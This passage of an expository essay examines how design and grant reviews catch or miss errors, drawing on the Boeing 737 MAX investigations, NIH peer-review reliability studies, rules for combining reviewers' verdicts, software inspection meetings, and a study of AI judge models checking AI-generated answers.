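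That error was the assumption in Boeing's hazard assessment that a crew would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and correct it within seconds. The company therefore rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" for which a single sensor was acceptable. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), in its final report on the Lion Air crash, found that such assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. Even a reviewer who had every document could have checked the analysis against those guidelines and approved it.

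Boeing's tests might have exposed the problem if they had reproduced the effects of a failed sensor. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing simulated only the stabiliser's movement. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to sort out several apparent problems at once. In both the test and the hazard assessment, Boeing treated the failure as a single event in one part of the aircraft, although its effects reached the crew through several systems.

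In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing made MCAS more powerful years later. If its hazard assessment had been revised to count that session as evidence against its assumption about pilots, each later change to MCAS would have been a reason to look at the single sensor again.

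As with the cracks in the bridge, the danger became visible while there was still time to act. The House committee reported that after the first crash, the FAA estimated that about 15 more fatal accidents would occur over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second crash happened before the correction was ready. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors and activates only once each time the nose is too high. A US law passed in December 2020 also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about design changes that would materially alter the safety information they have already submitted.

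### What accidents reveal about reviews

An accident investigation can establish in detail how a review failed. The NTSB showed that nobody outside the design firm had calculated the forces at node 11/12. This one case proves that an independently reviewed design can contain important parts that no independent reviewer has checked. The MAX investigations showed that an organisation can receive news of a change without the right people hearing about it. Anyone designing a review can look for the same gaps, without waiting for statistics, by asking who checks the connections and who hears about late changes.

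We can't tell from accidents how often reviews fail. Suppose that 200 designs each contain one dangerous error, and that one in five missed errors causes an accident. If reviewers catch 190 of the errors, there will be two accidents. If they catch only 100, there will be 20. In either case, investigators will find that review failed before every accident, because the errors that reviewers catch don't cause accidents.

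The same problem makes causes hard to identify. The Miami reviewer had a reduced fee, but nobody knows how many other reviewers accepted similar cuts and did thorough work, or how many had generous budgets and missed something just as serious. Hindsight adds to the difficulty, because leaving a connection out of a review looks inexcusable once it has failed, but beforehand it was one of many in the bridge.

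Studying more accidents helps only partly. In 1976, Matousek and Schneider published a study of about 800 structural failures and cases of damage, mostly to buildings. They judged that careful attention from the next person in the process could have caught about a third of the errors, and that additional checks could have caught more than half. This suggests that most of the errors were not especially hard to find. But the researchers already knew what each error was, and they had no comparable sample of errors that reviewers had caught. Reviewers working under a deadline would probably find fewer errors than these estimates suggest.

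There is very little systematic data on how many errors design reviews catch. Experiments with planted errors in requirements documents, such as those with NASA developers, come closest, but they tested individuals who read short documents over a day or two, not boards that followed a project for years. NASA's auditors examined whether staff completed the steps of the review process and asked participants for their opinions, but did not count the design errors that boards found or missed.

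The data for a better estimate may already exist, because NASA requires its technical teams to track the problems that reviewers raise and whether the project has resolved them. For each fault that later appeared in testing or flight, researchers could identify the first review at which the error was already in the documents and check whether anyone had raised it. There doesn't seem to be a published analysis of this kind for NASA's boards. Such an analysis would leave out errors that never caused a noticeable fault, but it could show which reviews tend to miss errors already in the documents.

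## Splitting a judgement into separate scores

Grant reviewers have to judge research that nobody has done yet, so they can't check it the way an engineer can recalculate the forces in a bridge design. Funding agencies therefore rely heavily on scores, and some ask for a separate score on each quality they care about. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is a useful example because researchers have analysed its records and also run close copies of its review panels.

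### From three reviewers to a funding decision

At NIH, a panel of scientists called a *study section* scores the applications in one field. An NIH official assigns each application to three members whose expertise fits it. Until 2025, each of the three wrote a critique and scored five criteria from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor): the significance of the problem, the investigators, the innovation, the approach (mainly the methods) and the research environment. Each also gave a preliminary overall score for the project's likely impact on its field.

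The official averages the three overall scores and removes the weaker applications. Panels traditionally discussed roughly the top half, but the emergency rules of 2025 reduced that share.

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, describe the meeting. The three assigned reviewers announce their preliminary scores and summarise their critiques, and the whole panel discusses the application. The three then announce their final scores, which may differ from their first ones. The other members vote privately, and anyone who votes outside the range of those three scores should tell the panel. The final score is the average of all the votes, multiplied by ten, so six votes of 2 and six of 3 give a score of 25. The NIH institute that would pay for the research then carries out a second level of review and decides what to fund, using the panel's score as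 a main guide.

Reviewers can weigh the criteria as they like, and in practice the overall score mostly reflects the score for approach. Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *NIH peer review*, analysed 7,471 reviews from 2014 to 2016. When a reviewer scored the approach one point worse, with the other criteria unchanged, the preliminary overall score was about 0.60 points worse. The figures were 0.26 for significance, 0.13 for innovation, 0.06 for the investigators and 0.02 for the environment. Of the reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion, only 43% changed their criterion scores to match, although NIH asks them to. The criterion scores an applicant receives may therefore not explain the final result.

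Scoring criteria separately doesn't guarantee that reviewers judge them separately. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, some proposals contained deliberate weaknesses in the approach, the investigator or both. These weaknesses also seemed to lower the scores for significance, innovation and environment, although the proposals' descriptions of those had not changed.

Psychologists have suggested that set criteria reduce bias by directing attention to merit. Erosheva and colleagues compared Black and white applicants matched on career stage, field and several other characteristics. The Black applicants' preliminary overall scores were 0.47 points worse on average, and differences in the criterion scores accounted for almost all of this gap. Scoring the criteria separately had evidently not removed the gap, though these data can't show how much of it came from bias and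 how much from other causes, such as reviewers' lower interest in certain topics.

### The 2025 reform

NIH changed the review criteria for most research project grants with application deadlines on or after 25 January 2025. NIH's *Progress on Implementation of the Simplified Review Framework* (2025) attributes the change to the complexity of the process and the risk that an applicant's reputation would affect the outcome. The University of Kentucky's *NIH simplified review framework* adds that a growing number of administrative checks had diluted reviewers' attention. It also explains that NIH could not drop the investigator and environment criteria because federal regulations require reviewers to evaluate both.

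The new framework groups the five criteria into three factors.

| Factor | Old criteria | How reviewers rate it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the research | Significance, innovation | One score from 1 to 9 |
| Rigor and feasibility | Approach | One score from 1 to 9 |
| Expertise and resources | Investigators, environment | Sufficient or not, with no number |

Reviewers still consider all three factors when they give an overall score. NIH staff have taken over some administrative checks, such as those on resource-sharing plans, according to CAIRIBU's *NIH Simplified Review Framework* (2025), a summary by a urology research network. In the announcement reproduced by UW Clinical Trials, NIH's acting director said that reputation might otherwise outweigh other factors.

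Removing the investigators' score may change less than it seems to, because that score already had little weight of its own. Reviewers still know who is applying, so if a famous name also makes them rate the methods more generously, that can continue under the new framework.

NIH's *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* (2026) presents interviews with panel chairs about the new framework. Chairs can say whether the new form is easier to use, but they are poorly placed to judge whether reputation now counts for less. Comparing scores from before and after the reform would also be difficult, because much else changed at the same time. NIH moved all first-level review from 24 offices into one centre during 2025, and the shutdown then delayed many reviews (Reed, *One Year Later*, 2026). A more informative test would have separate groups of reviewers score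 the same applications under the old and new frameworks.

### Agreement between individual reviewers

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) examined how 43 reviewers rated 25 applications in a close copy of the NIH process. They found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques.

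Reviewers also had no shared way of turning strengths and weaknesses into a score. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), a University of Wisconsin–Madison news article, reports that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers converted the same number of weaknesses into different scores. For example, two reviewers might list the same four weaknesses, but one thinks them routine and gives a 3, while the other gives a 5. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that they had read the application differently.

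Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, estimated how many reviewers it would take to overcome such differences. They used a study in which 412 scientists each scored three of 48 NIH applications, so that about 26 people scored each one. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between applications. If scores depended only on the application, reliability would be 1, and if they didn't depend on it at all, it would be 0. When a single score has reliability *r*, the average of *n* independent scores has reliability

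*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The average of three reviewers' overall scores had a reliability of only 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for a single reviewer. Forscher and colleagues estimated that it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5, which they consider a reasonable minimum for choosing grants. By the same calculation, it would take 36 to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. NIH's main review centre handled 66,697 applications in 2024. Assigning three reviewers to each would produce about 200,000 critiques, and assigning 12 would produce about 800,000.

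The scores for separate criteria were mostly no more reliable than the overall score. It would take 17 reviewers to rank applications by significance with a reliability of 0.5, and 21 for the significance scores themselves to be that reliable. Only the investigator criterion needed fewer than ten reviewers, perhaps because reviewers can count publications and earlier grants. NIH stopped scoring that criterion and one other in 2025. If reviewers agreed about investigators because they all deferred to reputation, NIH was right to accept less agreement.

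Reviews for real funding decisions in Norway were more reliable, though still well short of the usual standard of 0.75. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 90,000 reviews from four funders. A single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29, so the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

Correcting for some reviewers being generally harsher than others would have reduced disagreement in Norway by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement depended on the application, or on how a particular reviewer responded to it. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers differ mainly because each has a fixed way of turning weaknesses into scores. Choosing better-qualified reviewers might not reduce disagreement either, since reviews by subject specialists showed about 15% more of it. Specialists may notice more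 of the questions on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the hardest applications.

### What discussion changes

For their 2017 study, Pier and colleagues staged four panels of 8 to 12 experienced NIH reviewers, run by a retired NIH official. The panels reviewed 25 cancer research applications, though not every panel received all of them. NIH had funded 16 of the applications on the first attempt and the other nine only after revision. The panels saw the original versions of those nine. The 2018 analysis seems to use reviews from the same project, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

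The researchers measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the disagreement they observed with the disagreement they would expect by chance:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

For numerical scores, *D*ₒ is usually the average squared difference between two scores for the same application, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole set. Suppose two reviewers score three applications, giving the first 2 and 3, the second 4 and 4, and the third 7 and 6. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, so *D*ₒ is 0.67. Across all 15 pairs of the six scores, the average squared difference, *D*ₑ, is 6.93, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/6.93, or 0.90. As with Cohen's kappa, zero means the level of agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. Under Krippendorff's guidelines, scores are reliable when alpha is above 0.80, and values between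 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

| Scores compared | Alpha within a panel (average of four) | Alpha between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Alpha before the meetings was 0.084 when the assigned reviewers from all four panels were treated as a single group. The first between-panel figure is higher because it compares averages of three scores, which vary less than single scores.

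Discussion greatly increased agreement within each panel but did not make different panels more likely to reach the same result. One application, given the pseudonym Abel, received final scores of 20, 29 and 50 from three panels, and the fourth removed it before discussion. Some of the agreement within panels comes from the rule about the range of votes.

Panels also developed their own understanding of the scale. In one meeting, all three assigned reviewers gave an application a 4. The chair suggested that this was generous, given the serious concerns the panel had raised, and all three changed their scores to 5. The application finished with a score of 50 from that panel and 30 from another.

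Pier and colleagues go further and conclude that different panels agreed less after discussion than before, which is harder to establish. The alpha of 0.231 covers all 25 applications, whereas the later values cover only those that panels discussed. For the discussed applications alone, alpha between panels was already about zero (−0.012) before discussion. On the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the panels' average scores widened from 0.7 to 1.3 points. But panels discussed only applications with good preliminary scores, so the panels' starting scores for them were bound to be fairly close, and some widening was likely regardless of what was said. It is safer to conclude only that discussion did not bring the panels closer together. A Finnish study cited by Pier and colleagues, in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, also found that discussion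 did not improve reliability.

### Comparing only strong applications

NIH releases information only about applications it has funded, so all these staged reviews used applications that eventually won a grant. Alpha and reliability tend to be low in such a narrow group, even when reviewers differ no more than usual. If the two reviewers in the earlier example scored three strong applications as 2 and 3, 3 and 3, and 4 and 3, the differences between them would be the same as before, but the scores overall would vary much less. *D*ₑ would be only 0.8, and alpha would fall from 0.90 to 0.17.

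Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, make this objection to the 2018 study, which estimated a reliability of zero with a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.14. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications that covered the full range of quality, they estimated a reliability above 0.6. When they kept only the strongest applications, estimates of zero became quite likely. The 0.6 is probably the reliability of the average score from each application's reviewers. The spread of scores in the 2020 study of NIH reviews implies a reliability of roughly 0.3 for a single reviewer, and the average of three such reviewers' scores would have a reliability between 0.5 and 0.6.

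The Norwegian data contain a real example of this effect. Of the four funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest differences between reviewers' scores but also the lowest reliability, because most applications received similar scores. A study that measures disagreement in points can therefore make reviewers look very consistent even when reliability is low. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, report high agreement on applications to a European research programme and suggest that the generally high quality of the proposals may partly explain this agreement.

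Reviewers can evidently tell many weak applications from strong ones, so the staged reviews do not show that NIH scores are arbitrary across all applications. But NIH typically funds only 10% to 20% of applications, so its hardest decisions are between strong applications, on which reviewers agree least.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* describes a similar pattern. Under a hypothetical funding cut-off, pairs of reviewers agreed on about 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top ones, and the reviewers' expertise made no difference. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a strict cut-off puts most scores on the unfundable side. The Wisconsin researchers suggested that NIH could use review to remove the weaker applications and then choose among the rest by lottery.

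### Whether scores predict good research

Scores could still be useful if they predicted which projects would succeed. In a 2015 study of NIH grants, presented in *Does peer review choose the best science?*, Li and Agha found that better scores went with more influential research on average, after allowing for the applicants' earlier accomplishments. But Guthrie and colleagues, quoted by Hesselberg and colleagues, called peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance" in a 2017 literature review.

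These findings are compatible with each other and with low agreement. With a very large number of grants, researchers can detect a weak tendency even if individual scores are unreliable. But unreliable scores can't predict outcomes closely, because in theory the correlation between a score and a later outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If reliability is 0.2, the limit is about 0.45. A score could therefore be informative on average but still a poor basis for choosing between two applications near the funding line.

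Researchers mostly measure success by counting publications and citations, which critics say are poor guides to originality and rigour. Researchers also can't observe what rejected projects would have produced with the money, so they can only compare funded projects with one another. This is the same narrow range that makes agreement among reviewers look low.

### Scores without an answer key

Research on grant review provides little evidence of how many errors reviewers catch, because a proposal contains few errors that anyone can check. A statistician may show that a planned trial is too small, but nobody can prove that a project deserves a 2 for significance instead of a 4. When two reviewers disagree, there is no established correct answer to compare them with, and each may know something the other doesn't. The simulated reviews with deliberate weaknesses come closest to an experiment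 with planted errors. But a lower score in those reviews doesn't prove that the reviewer identified the weakness, especially as the weaknesses also seemed to affect scores for criteria that had not changed.

Grant review does offer some guidance on how to use criteria. Two reviewers of the insulin pump might both give safety a 3, one because of the double dose and the other because of a loose battery cover. The manufacturer can act on these findings only if the reviewers write them down. It might also help to have every panel in a specialty score the same few applications as a benchmark, as Pier and colleagues suggest. This could stop one panel from treating a 4 as generous while another treats it as harsh, but the Norwegian results suggest that much of the disagreement would remain.

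The effect of assigning different kinds of reviewers is easy to overestimate. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, describes a funder that added patients and other stakeholders to its panel of scientists for a second phase of review. Only 13 of the top 25 proposals after that phase had been in the top 25 after the first. The funder's researchers took this as a sign that the new reviewers had influenced the decisions. That may be right, but the two NeurIPS committees also chose quite different papers, even though both consisted of machine-learning researchers. To isolate the effect of the new reviewers, the funder would have needed a second panel of only scientists.

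Discussion also makes it hard to tell how dependable a panel is, because the final scores look the same whether members learned from one another or deferred to a confident colleague. Hesselberg and colleagues say the most direct test is to send the same applications to independent panels and compare the results, but that most funders would find this too expensive. A funder could test a small sample this way, as NeurIPS did, and collect every reviewer's scores before anyone meets.

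## Combining separate findings into one decision

Three reviewers of the same design usually return three different lists of objections, and someone has to decide which objections to act on. Requiring the reviewers to agree means discarding errors that only one of them found, while accepting every objection means the designers waste time on things that were never wrong.

### Counting objections

Suppose three reviewers check the insulin pump design independently. Each has a 0.29 chance of reporting any given error, as in the first *BMJ* paper, and a 0.10 chance of objecting to any given feature that is sound. The second figure is invented.

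If one objection is enough, the formula for repeat reading gives 64% of the errors reported, and objections to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the sound features. Under majority vote, at least two reviewers must object to the same thing. If each does so with probability *q*, the chance of a majority is

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³,

which gives 20% of the errors and 3% of the sound features. The table applies these rates to a design with 10 errors and 40 sound features that a reviewer might question.

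| Rule | Errors reported, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 40 | Share of all 50 judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 2.9 | 4.0 | 78% |
| One objection is enough | 6.4 | 10.8 | 71% |
| Majority vote | 2.0 | 1.1 | 82% |
| All three must object | 0.2 | 0.04 | 80% |

A majority of three reports fewer errors than one reviewer working alone. It still scores highest in the last column because most of the features are sound and the majority rarely objects. A group that approved every feature without reading the design would score 80%.

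Adding reviewers makes a majority vote worse at detecting errors here, because each reviewer is right only 29% of the time when faced with a real error. Five reviewers would report 15% of the errors by majority vote, and seven would report 11%. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. These reviewers are right 78% of the time overall, but they don't meet the stricter condition described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), which requires each juror to be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent.

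In this example, moving from majority vote to the one-objection rule catches 4.4 more errors and adds 9.7 false alarms, or about 2.2 for each additional error caught. The change is worthwhile if missing an error is more than about twice as bad as dealing with a false alarm. That is clearly true for a pump that can double a patient's dose, but it may not be for a short internal script.

Averaging scores can amount to either rule, depending on the pass mark. Suppose reviewers give safety a 1 if they see a dangerous fault and a 5 if they see nothing wrong. With three reviewers, one objection lowers the average to 3.7, and two lower it to 2.3. One objection therefore fails the design if the pass mark is 4, but it takes two if the pass mark is 3. If the only reviewer who notices the fault is cautious and gives a 3, however, the average is 4.3 and the design passes under either mark. So an average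 gives more weight to reviewers who use extreme scores, whether or not they have better reasons.

A chair or editor can consider the reasons behind each finding. If one reviewer writes that page 40 and page 130 give different amounts of insulin per motor step, an editor can confirm this in a minute, and it doesn't matter that the other two reviewers missed it. But the decision then depends on one person, who may not understand a technical objection or may trust a famous reviewer too much. The *BMJ* trials measured what reviewers reported, not what editors did with the reports, so they can't show how often editors make these mistakes.

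### Checking each objection

The one-objection rule makes more sense if an objection only triggers a check, rather than automatically blocking the work. With three reviewers and 40 sound features, even a flawless design would almost certainly attract at least one objection, so automatic blocking would make the rule unworkable.

If someone checks every objection, confirming 90% of the real errors and dismissing 80% of the false alarms, the group reports 58% of the errors and objects to 5% of the sound features, compared with 20% and 3% under majority vote. Even if the checker wrongly dismissed about two-thirds of the real errors that reviewers raised, the group would still detect about as many as under majority vote. The checker in this example would have about 17 objections to examine. This is usually much less work than another full review, because the checker already knows where to look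 and what is supposed to be wrong. Checking would also suit the novices who used COBPeer, because they found most of the missing information but raised many false alarms.

Researchers who compile medical evidence have to pick the relevant studies out of thousands of abstracts. Commonly, two people read each abstract independently, and they keep it if either thinks it may be relevant. Someone later reads the full papers and removes the irrelevant ones. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* reports a randomised trial in which 280 participants made 24,942 screening decisions. If two screeners each missed 13% independently, together they would miss less than 2%. The real figure is probably higher, because some abstracts will mislead nearly everyone.

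Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe an automated version for judging AI answers to difficult questions. A model rewrites each answer as a series of small steps and justifies each one with a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the question. Judge models then check the steps separately, and a single rejection holds up the answer. Because the judges are instructed to look for errors, they sometimes object to harmless shortcuts. A second check, called the pedantry filter, therefore examines each rejection. The judge must number every issue it found, and the filter can overrule the rejection only if all of them are trivial. This prevents a trivial complaint from discrediting a serious one on the same list.

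Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that the filter may dismiss a real error. Any second step carries this risk, including the meeting that most human organisations use.

### What meetings add

In a review meeting, people can find errors that nobody found alone and drop objections that turn out to be groundless. In a 1993 study of design inspections at AT&T, Lawrence Votta found that only about 5% of the defects were first found in the meeting. At that rate, according to McCarthy, Porter and colleagues in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, a team that finds 20 faults would already have found 19 of them before it meets.

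The figure was very different for code inspections at Lucent, where 30% of defects were first found in the meeting. Porter and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prepare more thoroughly for design inspections because design defects are likely to do more damage. They also suggest that design inspections have larger teams, which find more defects before the meeting.

McCarthy and colleagues found another possible reason when they asked developers how they worked. Some searched for defects before the meeting, but others only familiarised themselves with the code and left the search for the meeting. High rates of discovery in meetings were strongly associated with particular developers. In the 40% of code inspections with usable field notes, only 30% of the defects first found in meetings came out of a visible group discussion. Perhaps many of the others turned up simply because people were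 looking at the code a second time.

McCarthy and colleagues compared three ways for a review team to divide its time between searching alone and meeting. They had 21 graduate students, in teams of three, review documents describing a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control. Every team had two sessions with the same time limits. Some teams used the first session only to get to know the document, then searched for faults in a meeting. Others searched individually and then met. The rest searched individually twice and never met. The teams that never met found 46% of the known faults on average, compared with 23% for those that searched and then met, and 19% for those that searched only in the meeting.

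These averages come from only 13 reviews, and four of the five reviews without a meeting used the water-level document, on which teams generally did better. Within each document, reviews without a meeting still did better than the other two arrangements (47% against 29% and 38% for water level, and 42% against 23% and 15% for cruise control), but three of those six figures each come from a single team.

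Later work strengthens this result. After adding 27 professional developers, Porter and Votta reported that reviews without meetings found more defects. In the first session, everyone searched individually, and reviewers who would later meet did about as well as those who would not. The difference came from the second session, where reviewers who read alone a second time found more new faults than those who met. There was no sign that meetings were better at finding particular faults. A University of Maryland summary of Porter's research also mentions a case study of about 3,000 industrial inspections, in which those without meetings did as well as those with them.

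*Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) compared reviews with and without meetings, using 24 groups of three. Meetings took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more defects, but they reduced false alarms, and participants preferred them. Porter and Johnson reanalysed their separate experiments together in *Assessing Software Review Meetings* and found striking similarities in the results. *Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams in object-oriented design inspection* (2004), an experiment with 54 students, found that teams that met reported fewer real defects and fewer false alarms than the pooled lists of individual reviewers.

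Part of this pattern comes from the rule for combining findings. A team that never meets reports everything on its members' lists, so one reviewer's objection is enough to include an issue, while a team that meets reports only the issues that remain after discussion. The first kind of team should therefore report more real errors and more false alarms, even if nobody rereads anything.

A *meeting loss* is an error that someone finds alone but the team never reports. In one of the reviews by McCarthy and colleagues, a student working alone found a fault in the water-level document, but it was left out of the team's report because neither of the other two members had found it. Such losses averaged only about 5%, far too few to explain the difference between 46% and 23%. The second individual reading probably mattered more.

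However, 5% may be too low for real workplaces. The people who wrote the documents did not attend these meetings, so nobody was there to defend the work. Losses are also very hard to detect without a list of known faults. At Lucent, teams dropped about 26% of the issues that reviewers brought to meetings. Porter and colleagues counted an issue as a real defect only if it led the programmer to correct the code, so a real defect that a team wrongly dropped would go unfixed and be counted as a false alarm. They assumed such cases were rare but could not check this with their data.

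An organisation can limit the damage by keeping each reviewer's original list and writing down why the team dismissed each item. The team's agreement is not a good enough reason to dismiss an item, because members of the same grant panel also moved closer together while separate panels did not. If the extra time is mainly for finding errors, the experiments support a second individual reading, followed by a short meeting or a single checker to deal with the false alarms.

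### When majorities contradict each other

Suppose three reviewers agree that the pump deserves approval only if the software calculates the right dose and the motor delivers it. They vote as follows.

| Reviewer | Is the calculation right? | Does the motor deliver the dose? | Approve the pump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

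When approval requires two conditions, a majority of reviewers can accept each condition while a majority also refuses to approve, even though each reviewer is consistent. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of a defendant who is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and calls the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. With three conditions, each can have majority support even though every reviewer rejects the conclusion, because each reviewer objects to a different condition.

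Under a *conclusion-driven* procedure, the reviewers vote only on whether to approve the pump, and it fails. Under a *premise-driven* procedure, they vote on each of the two conditions, and the pump passes because both win a majority. When a work has to meet every condition, the premise-driven procedure is always at least as lenient as the conclusion-driven one, because a majority that accepts the work must also accept each condition.

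We can estimate the size of the difference using the earlier rates of 0.29 and 0.10. If exactly one of the two conditions is false, voting on the conclusion rejects the pump 30% of the time, and voting on the conditions rejects it 23% of the time. If the pump is sound, voting on the conclusion wrongly rejects it 9% of the time, compared with 6% for voting on the conditions. The extra rejections come from cases like the one in the table, where two reviewers object for different reasons. In those cases, the group rejects the pump without agreeing on anything the designers should fix.

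One might hope to find a cleverer voting rule that avoids the dilemma. List and Pettit proved that none exists if the rule has to meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of consistent opinions that the reviewers might hold.
- It treats all reviewers equally.
- It decides each claim only from the reviewers' opinions on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
- The group's judgements are complete (it takes a side on every claim), consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

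The theorem applies to any group of two or more people judging at least two separate claims, along with whether both are true. If the rule treats all reviewers alike and all claims alike, only the number of supporters can matter. In the table, two of the three reviewers support each of these claims: the calculation is right, the motor delivers the dose, and these are not both true. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts all three claims and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, it accepts none of them. But it must take a side on whether both conditions hold, so it has to accept that they do, and therefore that the calculation is right, which contradicts its failure to accept that claim.

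A group can avoid inconsistency only by giving up one of the assumptions. The premise-driven procedure does not treat all claims the same way, because it decides the conclusion from the premises. A chair with the final word can be consistent, but then the reviewers' judgments no longer count equally. The group could also leave a claim undecided until someone has investigated it. For the pump, this is surely the best option, because an engineer can measure on a test bench whether the motor delivers the dose.

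The dilemma can't arise if reviewers differ only in how strict they are, so that each accepts everything a stricter colleague accepts, because the majority verdicts are then those of the reviewer in the middle. It arises when reviewers object to different things, which is what an organisation hopes for when it gives them different questions or chooses them for different expertise.

The same problem can arise when a group makes decisions over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must then decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. Similarly, a board that reviews a design in stages can approve each decision by a clear majority and still end up with decisions that are inconsistent with each other.

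### Checkers that miss different errors

The calculations with three reviewers assume that their errors are independent, but reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who share evidence, methods or assumptions tend to be right or wrong at the same time, even under a secret ballot. If all three reviewers noticed exactly the same things, every combining rule would give a detection rate of 29%, and two of the reviewers would add nothing. Adding a checker that works differently may therefore help more than adding another copy of the same one, even if the different checker is no more accurate by itself.

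Saldivar and Slivinski looked for this effect in July 2026. They used an AI system's answers to 185 expert-level questions, of which 155 were correct and 30 were wrong. Theoria accepted 105 of the answers. For comparison, the researchers asked two *holistic* judges, Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex, to rate each answer as a whole, and took each judge's 105 highest-rated answers. All three methods did about equally well, each accepting seven or eight wrong answers.

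They measured overlap with the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of wrong answers that both methods accepted divided by the number that at least one accepted. It is 1 if two methods make exactly the same mistakes and 0 if they share none. The last column of the table shows how many mistakes each pair would share on average if each method's mistakes were drawn at random from the 30 wrong answers.

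| Pair | Accepted by both | Accepted by at least one | Jaccard index | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoria and Opus | 2 | 14 | 0.14 | 2.1 |
| Theoria and Codex | 4 | 11 | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| Opus and Codex | 4 | 11 | 0.36 | 1.9 |

Saldivar and Slivinski conclude that methods built in different ways notice different errors. The comparison between Theoria and Opus fits this well, since they shared no more mistakes than chance would produce. But Theoria overlapped with Codex exactly as much as the two holistic judges overlapped with each other. If different construction were the main reason for low overlap, Theoria should have shared fewer mistakes with both Opus and Codex than the two holistic judges shared with each other.

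The numbers are also very small. Only 15 wrong answers got past any of the methods, and the difference between 0.14 and 0.36 is about two answers. Even sharing four mistakes instead of two would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The overlap analysis also lists eight mistakes for Theoria, while the main results count nine, and only six questions appear on both lists. This may be because Theoria can revise an answer before accepting it. The researchers didn't run the same judge twice, which would be the most direct way to test whether a different checker is worth more than a repeated one.

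The same data show how the combining rules perform with real checkers. These figures follow from the published counts of accepted answers.

| Rule | Wrong answers rejected, out of 30 | Correct answers rejected, out of 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Theoria alone | 22 | 58 |
| Opus alone | 22 | 58 |
| Codex alone | 23 | 57 |
| One rejection is enough | 28 | 90 |
| Majority vote | 23 | 53 |
| All three must reject | 15 | 30 |

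Majority vote doesn't hurt detection here, because each method already rejects more than 70% of the wrong answers, but it is only slightly better than Codex alone. The one-rejection rule lets through just two wrong answers, which no way of counting votes could have caught because all three methods accepted them. But it also rejects more than half of the correct answers, so it would again need a good second step.

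A separate test gives better evidence that the way a checker works affects what it finds. Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 proofs and had GPT-5.5 check them as whole proofs and in Theoria's step-by-step form. The model caught 29 of 32 hidden assumptions in the step-by-step form, compared with 20 in whole proofs, probably because each step has to state what it relies on. It did equally well with both forms on arithmetic errors, circular reasoning and misapplied theorems. Overall, it caught 12 errors only in the step-by-step form and one only in the whole proofs. Combining the two reviews would therefore have caught 91 of the 95 errors, compared with 90 for the step-by-step review alone.

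## Estimating what the reviewers missed

When a review ends, the organisation has a list of the errors the reviewers reported, but not of the ones they missed. It can estimate how many they missed by planting errors in the work, by comparing the reviewers' lists, or by waiting to see what goes wrong later. All three methods are biased, and some of the biases favour one way of dividing a review over another, so they can make the worse arrangement look better.

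### Planting errors

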